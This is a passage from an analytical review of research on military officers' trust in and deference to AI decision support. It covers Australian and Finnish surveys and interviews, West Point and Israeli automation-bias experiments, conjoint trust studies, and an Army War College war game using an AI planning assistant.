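The statement was hard to answer because it combined managing an operation with giving orders to soldiers, and an officer might accept the first and reject the second. It was also about what AI *could* do, while many officers answered by explaining what it *should* do. Two officers with the same opinion might therefore have marked opposite ends of the scale, so the written comments are probably a better guide to what officers thought than the scores.

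The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" also caused some confusion. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers wanted a human *on* the loop, but in several of the comments they describe, officers ask for a human *in* the loop, making the final decision. The difference greatly affects a commander's influence, because a system with a human in the loop waits for a decision, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless someone objects in time.

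Opinion seems to have shifted towards wider use of AI during the period. Turunen and Keinonen also asked whether armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025 most of the officers who gave reasons wanted to use AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. The officers surveyed that autumn were new students, so the shift may reflect a different group as much as a change of mind. Officers who commented on relying directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield often set conditions, such as thorough testing and an understanding of how the system worked, and many still wanted a person to interpret the result.

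Turunen and Keinonen consider leadership more important than keeping a human in every decision. They argue that AI cannot replace the example a military leader sets or strengthen fighters' motivation, but none of their six statements tested this argument.

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, including policymakers, technical experts and military planners. Most put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally found acceptable, and given the choice would not have prioritised general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. These concerns are about losing control of AI altogether, so a practitioner could share them and still expect a battalion commander to work well with targeting software.

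No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked soldiers whether AI or robots would weaken the bonds within their own unit. The most direct figure on that question is still the 45.4 percent from 2019, which came from students who had not yet joined a platoon.

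## What serving officers said in interviews

The 2019 survey asked cadets to rate how much weakened command authority mattered to them, but not who they thought would gain the authority that commanders lost. A year later, researchers put more open questions to 17 serving Australian Army officers, who had far more experience than the cadets, and one senior civilian expert. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) reports these interviews, which covered how automation would affect command by 2030.

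The officers were thirteen lieutenant colonels, one major, one brigadier and two major generals. A lieutenant colonel typically commands a battalion of several hundred soldiers or holds a senior staff job. The researchers chose them from joint and army headquarters, divisions, brigades and single units because earlier writers had described a cultural divide between headquarters staff and regimental officers. The Australian Army paid for the research.

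The interviews took place in the second half of 2020, when these officers knew AI in command mostly as a plan. But they knew the battle management system, software that shows commanders and staff a shared digital map of friendly units and lets them send orders. One cavalry officer called it the army's third attempt at digital command. Using the same interviews, Neads, Farrell and Galbreath found in *Evolving towards military innovation* (2023) that both enthusiasts and sceptics based their opinions of AI on their experience with such systems. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how digital tools had already affected command than of how AI would affect it.

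### Headquarters that could not move

Several officers complained that digital systems had made headquarters bigger. Sensors and radios produced more reports, which staff had to process, often by hand in email and Excel. Major General Mick Ryan recalled a brigade headquarters on an exercise that had become too bloated to move. A large headquarters also needs generators and antennas, which help an enemy find it. Officers said the main lesson of the fighting in the Donbas, years before the full-scale invasion, was the destruction of Ukrainian headquarters.

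Automation might shrink headquarters by sorting reports and by letting more staff work from somewhere safe. The move to safer locations had already begun without much AI. Between 2014 and the time of the interviews, the part of a brigade headquarters that deployed forward on the army's Hamel exercises fell from about 250 people to 75, because the rest stayed in a protected area and worked over a data link.

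The officers disagreed about how much further this could go. Software might replace some support staff, but it would need specialists to maintain it. Brigadier Mark Ascough thought brigade headquarters had grown partly because counterinsurgency moved work down to them from divisions. If he is right, an army that wants smaller brigade headquarters must also return some of that work to divisions.

Moving staff to the rear can also blur who is in charge. Neads and colleagues cite American experience of "power struggles galore", in which officers at the front received conflicting directions from several distant superiors who all believed they had the right to intervene. The alternative is to process data close to the sensor, so that units transmit less and are harder to find, but senior commanders would then have less direct control. Ryan thought a headquarters should assume that the enemy would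 destroy it within ten minutes of seeing it, which rules out long daily radio conferences to explain the commander's intent.

Reliance on technical specialists could also affect the hierarchy. Most officers could not manage the existing digital systems while also making tactical decisions, so headquarters relied on military experts and sometimes on contractors. Data specialists may need to be paid according to what civilian employers would offer them rather than by rank. Major General Kathryn Toohey, whose published article Neads and colleagues quote, insisted that a highly paid corporal would still be different from a commander trained over many years. That is true of formal authority, but staff who depend on the corporal to keep their systems working may still listen to the corporal first.

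### The long-handled screwdriver

Soldiers call a superior's ability to adjust the work of distant subordinates the "long-handled screwdriver". Commanders once had to trust their subordinates after a battle began because they had few ways to intervene. The officers gave several reasons why commanders now do so. One was that small actions in Iraq and Afghanistan could have large political consequences. Another was the temptation of live video, which Ryan and Ascough, among others, said fascinated senior officers.

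Four lieutenant colonels, from the artillery, cavalry, signals and aviation, said the Australian Army prizes small-unit skills so highly that senior officers intervene at the lower levels where they feel most comfortable. One officer complained that the army had given decisions to the people who knew least about the situation, so any departure from the plan threw the whole system into confusion.

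In 2020, the battle management system gave senior officers little ability to monitor or control units below the brigade. Tactical radios could carry only about two kilobytes of data a second over most distances. Headquarters did not regularly track platoons and companies on the digital map, and some positions updated only every half hour. One cavalry officer said that in combat "fighting by voice is the only way".

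Some of the freedom that junior leaders still had may therefore have depended on poor radios. Better networks would take that freedom away, and AI could too. In their 2023 article, Neads and colleagues describe an army contract with Microsoft for software that turns spoken radio messages into text, which would give commanders more information from units that still communicated by voice. Officers also valued voice because a commander can hear a soldier's emotions and surroundings. A brigade commander reading a platoon's position in a transcript might not notice that its lieutenant was frightened.

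### Two meanings of mission command

The officers disagreed most clearly about whether their army practised mission command at all. The only major in the group, who worked at Army Headquarters, said the army had "good doctrine but it is the rare officer who practices it". An artillery lieutenant colonel said that mission command and micromanagement tended to go together.

Others thought these complaints rested on a misreading of the doctrine. They believed that mission command had never forbidden close supervision, and that a commander should delegate as much as each subordinate's competence justifies. By that standard, the army practised mission command every day, at least with officers whose superiors considered them capable.

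Suppose a brigade commander watches one battalion closely and leaves another alone. The major might see the close watch on the first battalion as a failure of mission command, while an officer with the more flexible view might see the handling of both battalions as examples of it. Their answers to a questionnaire could look like a disagreement about digital systems, much as the Finnish survey's scores could mislead, whereas an interviewer can ask what each officer means by mission command.

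Opinion may also have differed by rank. The paper's endnotes list eight of the 17 officers as supporting the more flexible view. These were the brigadier, both major generals and five of the 14 more junior officers. Senior officers may have found that view easier to reconcile with doctrine because they do the supervising.

This is weak evidence, though. The artillery officer who complained of micromanagement is also among the eight, and the endnotes list the brigadier among those who saw a tension between doctrine and practice. The three senior officers spoke under their own names while the others were anonymous, so they may have been more careful about what they said. If eight officers in a random sample of 17 held an opinion, the share of all officers who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 70 percent. These 17 were not a random sample, and none ranked below major,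 so the researchers did not hear from the captains, lieutenants and sergeants who are on the receiving end of micromanagement.

Automation could strengthen or weaken mission command, according to Neads and colleagues. If software made subordinate units more capable, their superiors might trust them with more. The risk of an enemy tracing their radio signals might also discourage superiors from intervening constantly. But if officers did not trust the software, automation could worsen the existing problems with mission command.

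The Australian Defence Force hopes for the first outcome. Its plan for "agile control" separates command from control. The senior commander sets the direction, and whichever unit or system is best placed coordinates the fight. For example, a brigade commander might let a forward company direct the drones, artillery and aircraft around it for an hour. The technology could make that possible, but the brigade commander would still have to avoid interfering.

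### Trust between ranks and trust in software

The officers' remarks about trust help explain why it is difficult to introduce delegation along with new equipment. Australian Army officers consider integrity as important as competence when deciding whom to trust. They value planning rehearsals and war games partly because working through a plan together creates a sense of common purpose and obligation. This resembles King's account of marines building a model of the ground. If software produced the plan in minutes, officers might save a night's work but lose one of the ways they learn to rely on one another.

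People judge a machine mainly by how well it works, and they can easily lose trust in it because of algorithm aversion. The major said that trust in human–machine teams had to come from "practice and lived experience". Many officers' experience had been discouraging. An artillery officer said that nobody above captain would use the battle management system because they lacked training, and others described colleagues switching it off when it did not help.

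A signals officer described a large exercise in 2017 in which the brigade commander was committed to using the battle management system, but the staff could not make it work usefully. They ran the headquarters in the traditional way and used the system as a kind of slide show for briefing the commander, who did not realise this.

The commander in that story had full formal authority, and the staff appeared to obey. But the commander did not know how the headquarters worked and had lost some influence over it, even though no software had made a decision. Judged by how often the staff opened it, the program would have looked like a success. The story also fits Galliott and Wyatt's prediction that a platoon would find reasons to leave a distrusted robot behind, although the reluctant users here were headquarters officers.

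A cavalry lieutenant colonel feared that automation would let "weak-minded officers" leave their decisions to machines, and that others might hesitate to overrule a computer because they could not later prove in court that their own judgement had been better. Neads and colleagues attribute these fears to "some participants", but their endnote lists only this interview. They conclude that commanders could keep their legal responsibility while their authority weakened in practice.

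Other officers expected resistance instead. The artillery officer who had complained of micromanagement said that commanders dislike any decision-making process that is not their own, especially if a machine makes the decision. Two officers at Army Headquarters questioned how anyone could trust algorithms they did not understand. These answers may reflect the officers' equipment as much as their character. People rarely defer to a map that puts friendly units in the wrong place, so officers who had seen mainly unreliable systems had little chance to become dependent on them and might behave differently with software that was usually right.

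Several of the officers' worries were about status. Australian soldiers have an egalitarian tradition and admire skill in close combat, so managing large formations already carries less prestige. Automation could move commanders, and soldiers too, even further from the fighting. One officer feared that AI would take people away from "interesting tasks", meaning combat. Neads and colleagues suggest that the army's ideal of "mateship" will continue to matter, but their paper covers relations between commanders and subordinates in much more detail than bonds within a squad.

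### How culture affects what a system does

Neads and colleagues argue that an army's culture, meaning the beliefs and habits its officers share, influences how a technology affects command. They cite the French Army of 1940, whose tanks were in many respects better than Germany's. French officers doubted that conscripts with short training could carry out offensive operations, so they dismissed the possibilities of armoured manoeuvre and planned a defensive war, which they lost.

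The battle management system's effect on headquarters depends on more than its software. The same digital map could help a company commander coordinate with neighbouring companies or help a brigadier direct all of them. In Australia, it mostly reinforced the existing hierarchy because the people at the top received the fullest picture. An internal army discussion paper argued that teams of people and autonomous machines could instead spread information sideways among units.

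That much is convincing, but culture is less useful for predicting which result an army will get. Australian officers' pride in small-unit tactics gives them a reason to interfere with junior leaders, but their army also says it believes in empowering those leaders, so its culture could explain either outcome after the event. American and British forces also developed the habit of intervening from above, despite their different traditions. One American commentator compared digital communications to crack cocaine for generals. The habit may come more from the pressures on senior officers that Johnson described than from anything particularly Australian.

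In their 2023 article, Neads and colleagues give more weight to what these armies have in common. Allied officers went through similar digital programmes, served together in Afghanistan and read one another's plans. The Australians broadly agreed that faster operations were desirable, and disagreed mainly about whether AI could make them possible. Neads and colleagues expect such disagreements to help an army settle on changes its officers will accept, but warn that those which continue after an official decision can undermine the chain of command.

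### Later interviews

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute in London, drew on interviews with experts and users in defence, universities and industry. Commanders need to trust an AI system's purpose, inputs, processing and outputs, but Balis and O'Neill consider trust in the surrounding organisation the hardest kind to build and probably the most important. They recommend that armed forces reconsider the size, location and membership of headquarters instead of adding AI to the ones they have. Because the interviewees were a mixed group, the paper cannot show how many commanders would welcome that change.

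Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes a former senior military official who had helped deploy AI in combat. The official said that about two weeks into a conflict, when a headquarters has worked through its prepared list of targets, commanders demand more and want to know how fast the staff can produce them. The Australian lieutenant colonels had worried about superiors who watched too closely, whereas this official described superiors who press for more output. Under that pressure, an officer who stops to check a recommendation is holding up the targets the commander wants.

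The official also suspected that, in the rush to deploy AI, nobody had put measures in place to keep its users' judgement sharp, and guessed that the AI companies had only one or two people on site to help, if any. French Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on modernising its forces and also spoke to Defense One, said that people must remain able to criticise what AI shows them. A news outlet's interviews with two senior figures, one of them anonymous, cannot establish how officers in general have experienced these systems. But the official's complaint about support resembles what the Australians said about the battle management system six years earlier.

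Outside technologists may supply some of that help. In a 2025 book on AI in the armed forces, King describes civilian technologists working alongside military staff in operational headquarters, and argues that AI is changing how armed forces are organised more than it is automating war. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo objects that King's own evidence from Gaza suggests a smaller role for the officers, who had time to do little more than approve the algorithm's selections. The former official's account of demands for more targets suggests how a headquarters could reach that point without its commanders ever deciding to hand over authority.

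## Experiments on whether military personnel defer to AI advice

In an experiment, researchers write the recommendations themselves, so they can count how many people follow the wrong ones. Few headquarters could make that count in wartime, because nobody has a complete list of the wrong recommendations. The former official who described commanders demanding more targets did not say how often their staffs had approved a bad one.

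That count matters for command authority because a commander who accepts wrong advice still signs the order and is still responsible for the result. The commander keeps formal authority, but someone or something else has made the judgement. The Patriot missile crews who shot down an American F-18 in 2003 were in this position. Patriots also hit a British Tornado that year, and the two incidents killed three aircrew. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, investigators found that the operators had gone along with the system despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong.

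People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The crew kept their influence over the outcome but used it badly. Officers who fear for command authority are mostly worried about the Patriot crews' mistake of trusting a system that was wrong.

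### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

In May 2025 a course director at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers, and 236 completed Kahn and colleagues' online experiment. All were taking a compulsory international relations course, so they came from every field of study. They earned a tiny amount of course credit for about twelve minutes' work. For comparison, the researchers used results from an identical experiment that two of them had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

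Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. The first five were easier, and participants could see enough to find the right answer.

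After most of their answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias if, for example, a cadet correctly identified an aircraft as friendly but changed the answer to "hostile" after the AI called it hostile. They counted it as algorithm aversion if a cadet stuck with "hostile" after the AI correctly called the aircraft friendly. They included only the easier pictures in these counts because nobody could check the AI's advice by looking at the harder ones.

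| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The second and third rows differ because they have different denominators. The 516 and 1,592 trials appear to include every easier picture with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of these trials, which left no opportunity for automation bias, so including them roughly halves the rate. For the third row, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The third row is therefore the better measure of how often people accept a wrong recommendation, which it puts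 at about one in twelve for the cadets and nearly one in five for the civilians.

The estimate for the cadets is imprecise because it rests on only 20 mistakes. Its plausible range is 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The cadets may have been harder to mislead because they were better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The gap between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, although a score from five pictures is a crude measure of skill. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts a person only if their first answer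 was right. If the cadets were also more accurate in the main task, wrong advice contradicted them more often than it contradicted the civilians, yet they still deferred to it less.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they received about 258 correct recommendations and were counted as rejecting 229 of them, or nearly nine in ten. That would be strange for people who were good at the task, so the count probably includes trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. For example, a cadet who identified an aircraft as friendly, and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one, may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

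Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and that the cadets were no less averse than the civilians. If the count includes cases where people agreed with the AI, the figures support neither conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that people who kept their answer may simply have been confident in it.

The cadets also responded to what they had read about the adviser. They changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing and 4.6 percent of the time when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. (The paper's summary table gives higher rates of switching overall, at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the civilians.)

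One sentence about the AI adviser's testing nearly doubled the cadets' readiness to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the claim about testing were true, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, however much testing the adviser had supposedly had. Claims about testing in a manufacturer's brochure might have the same effect on a brigade staff.

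Trust scores predicted behaviour poorly. On a scale of trust in AI from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. The groups did differ on one questionnaire item, which asked whether AI is more accurate than humans. Among the civilians, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among the cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points. Surveys that report only an overall trust score might not show this difference.

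The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, and that the public's understanding of AI has changed little since. But three years of seeing chatbots make things up could have made civilians more cautious too. The civilians lived in nine countries, and 43 percent of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. The experiment therefore cannot establish whether West Point's teaching explains the cadets' better results.

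### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to testing how personnel decide whether to approve a strike that may kill civilians than tests of identifying aircraft in pictures. The paper, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer more or less to AI than to human analysts.

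Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that military personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, particularly when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that features explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion to AI advice, but Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap. Neither account gives the size of the gap.

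This evidence is still important because the sample was more than eight times as large as West Point's and came from a country whose armed forces had recently used such systems in war. Scholars of law and ethics often assume that officers will approve whatever the machine recommends. Shereshevsky objects that these scholars usually have no evidence for this assumption, and that they ignore research on people's reluctance to trust algorithms when the stakes are high.

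However, comparing how people respond to AI and human advice does not show whether they rely on either too much. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes are mistakes. If officers approve 80 strikes when the proposals come from human analysts, they approve at least 20 mistakes. If they approve only 70 when the same proposals come from an AI, they still approve at least 10 mistakes. These officers are averse to the AI compared with human analysts, yet still rely on it too much. The West Point experiment could detect such overreliance because the researchers counted how often people followed wrong advice.

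Refusing a strike in an experiment also has no real consequences, whereas a commander who leaves an enemy artillery battery alone may lose soldiers to it. Kahn and colleagues cite research that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which would make refusing easier when civilians might die. The ease of refusing cannot explain why participants treated the two sources differently, since they could refuse either, but it may have made them more cautious overall than officers whose superiors are demanding more targets. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them, given press reports of operators in Gaza approving targets in as little as twenty seconds.

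The finding about explanations is encouraging only if people who receive them approve more good recommendations but not more bad ones. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the AI's advice more thoughtfully. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

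Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. With the lawyer Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that the laws of war allow but do not require armies to attack lawful targets, and that armies have often held back simply because they could not attack everything. As an example, Shereshevsky says human analysts might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day.

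At 50 targets a day, the AI would produce 18,250 a year. Even if commanders were much more sceptical of the AI, approving only half of its targets but 80 of the analysts' 100, they would approve 9,125 of the AI's targets, more than a hundred times as many. Deciding which lawful targets to leave alone is part of the art of command, and a commander who receives 50 a day may have little time for it. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding. Commanders could also respond by setting stricter rules about which targets reach them.

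### A simulated checkpoint in Australia

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested how people decide whether to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, also the site of Galliott and Wyatt's survey, watched short films and aimed a crosshair with a mouse. They played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on reconnaissance. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so being armed was not enough to show hostile intent.

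Each cadet watched 12 clips of about twenty seconds. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin towards a soldier, holding a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a soldier. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a product that recognises objects in video. The researchers made some of the labels wrong and left other clips unlabelled.

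Cadets were about as likely to make the right decision whether the labels were correct, wrong or absent, with no statistically significant difference. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on their own eyes, and point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will take notice of its advice.

What the stranger was holding had a large effect on the cadets' decisions. The published coefficients imply that in the clearer version of the cabin clips, cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time if the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time if it was a camera, which would mean they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have raised that lower figure considerably but did not noticeably do so. In the other set of clips, cadets were right about 95 percent of the time, so labels could hardly have helped.

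With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. When the stranger in the clearer cabin clips held a camera, correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions by about nine percentage points, from 29 percent to 38, within the margin of error. An effect of that size would prevent nine wrongful shootings in every hundred such encounters, which would matter to an army.

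Dobos and colleagues had also told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and they suspect that this led some cadets to ignore the labels. An army would have to give the same warning, since it is true, but a warning strong enough to stop people from trusting wrong labels may also lead them to ignore correct ones.

A label that reads "camera" gives the gunner a fact without recommending whether to fire. Salatino and colleagues (2025) found more influence when an AI favoured one choice. In their experiment, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be hurt. Support from an AI that leaned towards attacking or towards restraint affected the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either one.

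That drop in responsibility matters because commanders must answer for their decisions even when software contributed to them. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to share the blame if something goes terribly wrong. If people defer for that reason, experiments in which nobody dies may underestimate how often they will defer in war.

The Australian and West Point cadets could compare the AI's output with a picture in front of them. In Pfaff's terms, they were solving puzzles, whereas a brigade commander judging an enemy general's intentions faces a mystery. People who reject an AI's advice when they can see that it is wrong might still defer to it when they can't tell.

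### What senior officers say they would trust

In a conjoint experiment, people rate descriptions of whole systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature changed the ratings. In the 2019 survey, people were asked about one concern at a time.

In October 2023 Lushenko gave nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine such descriptions each, which produced more than 800 ratings. The article appeared in January 2026. The nine features were:

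- whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose
- its precision
- how much control people kept
- how many civilians it killed
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it.

An officer might have read about an aerial system that carries out strikes with moderate precision and without human control, and then about a ground system that collects intelligence under partial human control. After each description, the officer rated the system from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

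Because the features vary independently, each can be studied separately. Fully autonomous systems received an average rating of 0.59, and systems that shared control with a person received 0.68. Both groups contained a similar mixture of purposes, levels of precision and casualty figures, so the difference of 0.09 must come from autonomy or from chance. Statisticians call this difference an average marginal component effect. These are some of the effects that Lushenko found:

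| Change in the system | Change in average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| Most instead of fewest civilian deaths | −0.31 |

Lushenko describes these as changes in the probability of trust, but the officers gave ratings, so they are changes in the average rating. A change of 0.11 is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale, and 0.31 is about one and a quarter points. Civilian deaths had the largest effect partly because their range was so wide, from at most two to hundreds. The effect would probably have been smaller if the worst system had killed ten people.

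The officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. They distrusted full autonomy most when the system also carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Their trust did not clearly depend on whether the system flew or drove, or on whether China, Russia or an ally also had it.

International and American regulation both raised trust, with average ratings of 0.67 and 0.66. Lushenko suggests that international oversight may be attractive partly because it spreads accountability when civilians die, and that approval from Congress may help shield commanders from blame. If so, some officers see regulation as protection as well as a limit on what they can do. The evidence on Congress is weak, since the result would not pass the usual test of statistical significance.

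The ratings were fairly consistent. Lushenko showed officers the same description before and after the others, and their answers matched 87 percent of the time. But the sample is small and does not represent the US military, and the officers answered without the fatigue or anxiety of a real crisis.

The article is about AI for "strategic-level decision-making", such as advice on whether to escalate a war, but the survey scenario asked officers to imagine a large war in which "US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled military technology" against an equal opponent. An officer who then read that the technology was airborne, precise and used for strikes would probably picture a drone. "Airborne" does not apply to software that advises a president's military staff, and "precision" means little when the question is whether an adversary will back down. Lushenko (2024) presents the same survey in *Trust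 but verify* as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the wording much better.

Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably carry over across levels of war, because senior officers are responsible for connecting battlefield operations to strategy. Lushenko suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the experiment with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. They have some reason to do so, because the level of decision did affect trust in a separate experiment Lushenko ran at the same colleges in the same month.

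### Supporting systems without trusting them

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes that second experiment, in which each officer read one of five scenarios. Four varied whether the AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether a human or a machine supervised. The fifth specified neither. Officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

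Trust was lowest when a machine supervised strategic decisions, at 18.8 percent below the level in the group whose scenario gave no details. When a human supervised those decisions, trust was 10.5 percent below that level. Officers most supported machine-supervised AI on the battlefield, which Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, but they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suspects they feel obliged to accept it because it underlies the US Army's and Navy's emerging ideas about how to fight.

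A less worrying explanation is that support without trust can reflect good judgement. A commander might not trust a mine-clearing robot to work every time, but still support using one that succeeds only nine times out of ten because the alternative is to send a soldier. Survey ratings of trust and support cannot distinguish this judgement from obedience.

If Lushenko is right about obligation, though, officers would be deferring to their own institution, and an experiment on automation bias would not detect that. An officer could reject every piece of wrong advice in the West Point task and still sign a procedure that allows the same program to classify aircraft by itself. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue about orders that if senior officers write procedures telling operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are responsible for the resulting mistakes,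 which the operators' own bias did not cause.

### Rank, staff pressure and repeated use

The participants in these experiments answered individually. No superior had already endorsed the AI's recommendation, and no one was pressing them to answer quickly.

In a headquarters, an AI recommendation might pass through an analyst, an operations officer and a commander. If each misses one wrong recommendation in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three when they check independently, but one in ten gets through when the operations officer and the commander assume that the analyst has checked it. Even if each person did as well as the West Point cadets when tested alone, the headquarters could therefore approve a hundred times as many wrong recommendations as it would with three independent checks.

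Rank could make deference to AI advice worse. A captain who doubts the software may stay quiet if a colonel has praised it, or if the staff has promised the commander thirty targets by noon. But a staff can also catch mistakes that one person would miss, and a sceptical sergeant major might do more to prevent deference than an on-screen warning. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams to test the effect of procedures, and recommend studying non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers.

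The experiments were also short. The West Point cadets judged ten aircraft after practice, and the advice they received was wrong about half the time, an error rate that would keep an army from knowingly buying the system. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who handles 40 recommendations a shift from a program that is wrong once in 200 will see an error every five shifts on average. After a few months, the officer may check the advice much less carefully than a cadet who has used the program for twelve minutes.

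Real systems can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. Kahn and colleagues could not test this, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice. The lieutenant at the river crossing found enemy vehicles on a track that was not on the map. A commander who relied on software to report movement near the village, and received no alert, would have had no recommendation to reject.

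The researchers also did not ask what subordinates thought of the person making the decision, although a commander's standing depends on it. A study could describe two lieutenants to a group of sergeants and ask which one they would rather serve under. Both lieutenants ordered a strike that killed civilians. One had doubts but followed the software, and the other overruled its warning that civilians were present. If the sergeants preferred the one who followed the software, officers would have a reason to defer to it even when they trusted their own judgement more.

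## What war games and staff exercises showed

Unlike the West Point cadets, officers in a headquarters rarely judge an AI's advice alone. They argue with colleagues, work under time pressure and face an enemy who reacts. A war game can reproduce some of these conditions by having people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. A staff exercise simulates the work of a headquarters, such as writing plans and orders, sometimes without an opponent. American staff colleges and the US Air Force have used AI in both, and their accounts describe how groups of officers behave when some of their advice comes from AI.

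### A flawed plan at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, officers at the US Army War College played a war game about the Pacific. They were on a course for theatre army staffs, which plan for a whole region. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe one team that had Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using AI at first. When they allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

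The AI system Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, this deference delayed the changes the team needed and nearly made it lose the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf blame both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. Anchoring can happen without a machine, and the team might have lost the same half hour if a confident colonel had sketched the same plan on a whiteboard. The remark about the machine is more worrying, because the player treated its approval as a reason to discount a fault the team had already found. Sparrow and Henschke predicted that people would come to treat a machine's advice as an order. One player seems to have done so here, while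 the others wanted to change the plan.

The War College already knew that Donovan was weak at this kind of work. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that a week-long game in late May had shown that it was poor at calculation and geography and had a poor memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for improvements, so the faults remained.

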